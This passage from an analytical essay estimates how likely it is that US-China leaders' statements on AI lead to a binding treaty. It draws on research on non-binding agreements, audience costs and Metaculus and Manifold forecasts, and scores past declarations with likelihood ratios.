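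The AI statements have revealed no comparable progress. A forecaster should allow for the possibility of secret talks, but should give these statements less weight than one that did reveal progress.

### Whether non-binding agreements lead to treaties or replace them

Even a sincere promise on AI might never become law, because both governments might be content to leave it as a political commitment. According to Charles Lipson's 1991 article *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, governments choose informal agreements because they are quick to make and easy to change, need no ratification, and spare leaders a formal and visible pledge. All of these advantages would appeal to governments dealing with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

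The most extensive data on American practice come from Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. They built two databases of more than 3,000 non-binding agreements, one for joint statements and communiqués and the other for more formal documents. Many of the formal documents were not public, so they sent freedom of information requests to more than twenty federal agencies. They also interviewed American officials and surveyed experts and officials from more than a dozen countries.

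Binding agreements have become much rarer. The figures that Bradley and colleagues collected from their own earlier work and other sources show the decline:

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 a year | 257 a year |
| George W. Bush | About 12 a year | 230 a year |
| Barack Obama | About 5 a year | 148 a year |
| Donald Trump, first three and a half years | 5 in total | No comparable average |
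| Joe Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in total | No comparable average |

A State Department series that includes both kinds of agreement also shrank, from 102 entries for 2016 to 62 for 2022. Meanwhile, American governments relied more on non-binding agreements. Most of the consequential agreements made under Obama, Trump and Biden were of this kind. Many other countries reported a similar shift.

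Presidents have strong reasons to prefer non-binding agreements. They do not need Congress to approve them, and they claim the power to make them on almost any subject. When members of Congress asked John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied, "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

These figures suggest, but do not prove, that non-binding agreements often replace binding ones. Bradley and colleagues classified agreements by features such as content, subject and how clearly the text was non-binding, which cannot show how many of the 3,000 later became law, or how many would have been treaties if the Senate had been easier to persuade. Finding out would require tracing each agreement forward and looking for a binding one on the same subject.

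Some leaders' statements have led to treaties and others have not. The American and Soviet statements of 1963 on nuclear weapons in orbit became part of a treaty four years later. The G20 adopted the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, but it remained a political commitment. Some advocates of cooperation on AI, including MacCarthy and Schonander, want it to stay informal. If informal cooperation worked, officials would have less need of a treaty.

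A president in 2026 is less likely to send the Senate a treaty of any kind than one in the 1990s was, so the base rate should be lower even before any summit begins. Executive agreements would also count as binding and have declined more slowly, so the chance of a binding agreement has fallen less than the chance of a treaty.

A binding agreement might also change very little. Raustiala (2017), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from the depth of its demands, and notes that some agreements only ratify the existing situation. A treaty that repeated the Lima principle would probably do that, but a prediction of binding rules would still be correct. Forecasters should therefore say how demanding they expect a treaty to be.

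### The price of a broken promise

A promise is better evidence if breaking it would hurt the leader who made it. Leaders who expect that harm are less likely to make the promise if they do not intend to keep it, which pushes the likelihood ratio above one.

Political scientists have studied this mostly through threats. In 1994 James Fearon argued that leaders who threaten another country in public and then back down lose support at home, a penalty now known as an audience cost. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out of the crisis. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who looked at actual crises, were more sceptical in 2011. They found that leaders usually avoid clear threats, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches earlier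 words.

Promises to cooperate may work differently, since voters may not mind a president breaking his word to a rival. But the sceptics' point about vague wording applies to both. Voters cannot easily punish Trump for abandoning "joint guardrails" that he never described. Xi faces no competitive elections, though he might lose standing with officials or foreign governments.

The other country can also penalize a broken commitment. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists reasons why negotiators prefer binding agreements, including damage to the reputation of a government that breaks its word, retaliation by the other side, and the chance to signal commitment. Governments that choose a nonbinding form when they could have chosen a binding one therefore give a weaker signal. But a binding treaty does not guarantee a quick penalty. The United States accused Russia of violating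 the INF Treaty in 2014 and did not withdraw until 2019.

How much a leader would lose by breaking a promise on AI depends heavily on whether anyone could notice the violation. A breach of the Lima principle would probably stay secret. A failure to use the incident channel might be easier to notice if the incident became public, although Berkowitz pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify.

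The promised November session is a small test of how much leaders' statements should change a forecast. Officials may not have met, and if they didn't, neither president has faced obvious consequences.

China's agreement at Lima does tell us something, though, because China had resisted for months, according to GZERO Media. It may have worried that the Americans would use one nuclear promise to press for others. If so, its agreement was mildly informative even though the promise itself was easy to keep.

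### What forecasters have predicted

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has a question close to the outcome that matters here. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which opened on March 12, 2024, asks whether the two countries will "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" by certain years. A similar Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks only whether they will have signed one. The table gives the forecasts in stored copies of these questions, including later figures from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of related questions. The dates are when each copy was stored, so they show only roughly when each forecast was current.

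| Question | Copy stored | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty | December 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not shown |
| Signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed a treaty | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

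Metaculus showed the same forecasts in December 2024 as it had in October, before Lima. If the forecasters had given the Lima affirmation a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their estimate for 2030 would have risen from 20 to 27 percent. They may have considered the affirmation almost uninformative. But Trump was elected in the same period, which could have cancelled out any increase. Many of the forecasters may also never have returned to the question, which had only 22 forecasters even in October 2025.

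Forecasts from such small groups depend heavily on who takes part. In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave a 71 percent chance that the two countries would sign a treaty by 2040. That was almost twice the chance another small group had given that both would be parties to one. Signing is easier than ratifying, as SALT II showed, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. By October 2025, the signing question had seven more forecasters, and the forecast chance of signing by 2040 had dropped to 50 percent.

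A more popular question, "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?", had 144 forecasters and a forecast of 9 percent in a copy stored in June 2026. It was listed beside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* An agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, would demand more than a treaty that only monitored development, but the title does not require the agreement to be legally binding. The forecast could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the chance of binding rules.

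Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, provides weaker evidence. In March 2026, its question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* had about nine traders and gave a 23 percent chance of such a halt before 2034. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. To count, the moratorium needed serious enforcement, but it could be a coordinated policy instead of a treaty.

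Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* covers a much smaller step. It resolves yes if, by the end of 2027, the two governments publish a joint commitment to a specific test or method for evaluating AI. In May 2026 the site showed a 25 percent chance, but nobody had placed a bet. An automated forecasting system had put the chance at 7 percent.

Before the Washington summit in September, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but described a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The summit's results fit that prediction, though the paper gave no probability.

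None of these forecasts matches the outcome exactly. All of them predate the September announcements, so they cannot show whether forecasters changed their minds after Washington or Shenzhen.

### Which features deserve the most weight

The eleven earlier declarations at least show which details set the successful ones apart. All three successes named a deadline for finishing an agreement, but only one of the eight failures did, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. All three also promised talks and named an object. Half the failures promised talks, for a ratio of 2, and six named an object, for a ratio of about 1.3. Multiplying these ratios would count the same evidence repeatedly, because every declaration with a deadline also named talks and an object.

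Such a small sample exaggerates differences. A common correction adds half a case to each count, which reduces the ratio for deadlines from 8 to about 5. All seven declarations without a deadline failed to produce an agreement, but if one in ten such declarations succeeded, seven failures in a row would still happen nearly half the time. The ratios also compare declarations only with one another, so a vague declaration may be a worse sign than a detailed one but still a better sign than no declaration.

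With those cautions, a deadline for finishing an agreement deserves the most weight. An instruction to negotiate comes second, because without one officials can meet indefinitely and have nothing to sign. A defined limit comes third. Agreed wording comes last because many failed declarations also had it, but the other three count only if the wording is agreed.

The table scores the AI statements on these features, with one point for each feature that is clearly present and half a point for each that is partly present.

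| Feature | Woodside, 2023 | Lima, 2024 | Washington, 2026 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction to negotiate | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Defined limit | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed wording | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | ½ | 1½ | 1½ | 0 |

Woodside earns half a point because both governments reported a promise of talks but described the purpose of the talks differently. Lima earns a full point for wording because the two governments used the same ten words on nuclear weapons, but only half a point for setting a limit because they did not define human control.

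Washington earns half a point for an instruction because officials had to set up an incident channel, but nobody told them to negotiate limits. The November date was for a meeting, not an agreement. Xi had suggested something slightly more ambitious in his talks with Trump on September 24, when he said the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The passages on AI that the governments later published mention an exchange of views but no joint work against misuse.

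Shenzhen scores zero because the military principle rests on Bessent's word alone. Matching words from Beijing would raise the score to 1½.

Lima and Washington have the same total, but Washington is slightly stronger evidence of a future agreement because it gave officials a task. But the task was to build a channel, which they could do without ever discussing a limit. The 1985 Geneva statement would score at least 2½ on the same scale, even without a deadline.

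A statement on AI could score all four points in one sentence. For example, the presidents might jointly instruct named officials to finish by June 2027 an agreement under which each country declares every data centre above 10 megawatts. The Vladivostok statement of 1974 would have scored four points, but the treaty it led to never entered into force. Even with a likelihood ratio of 5, such a statement would raise a 3 percent chance to only about 13 percent.
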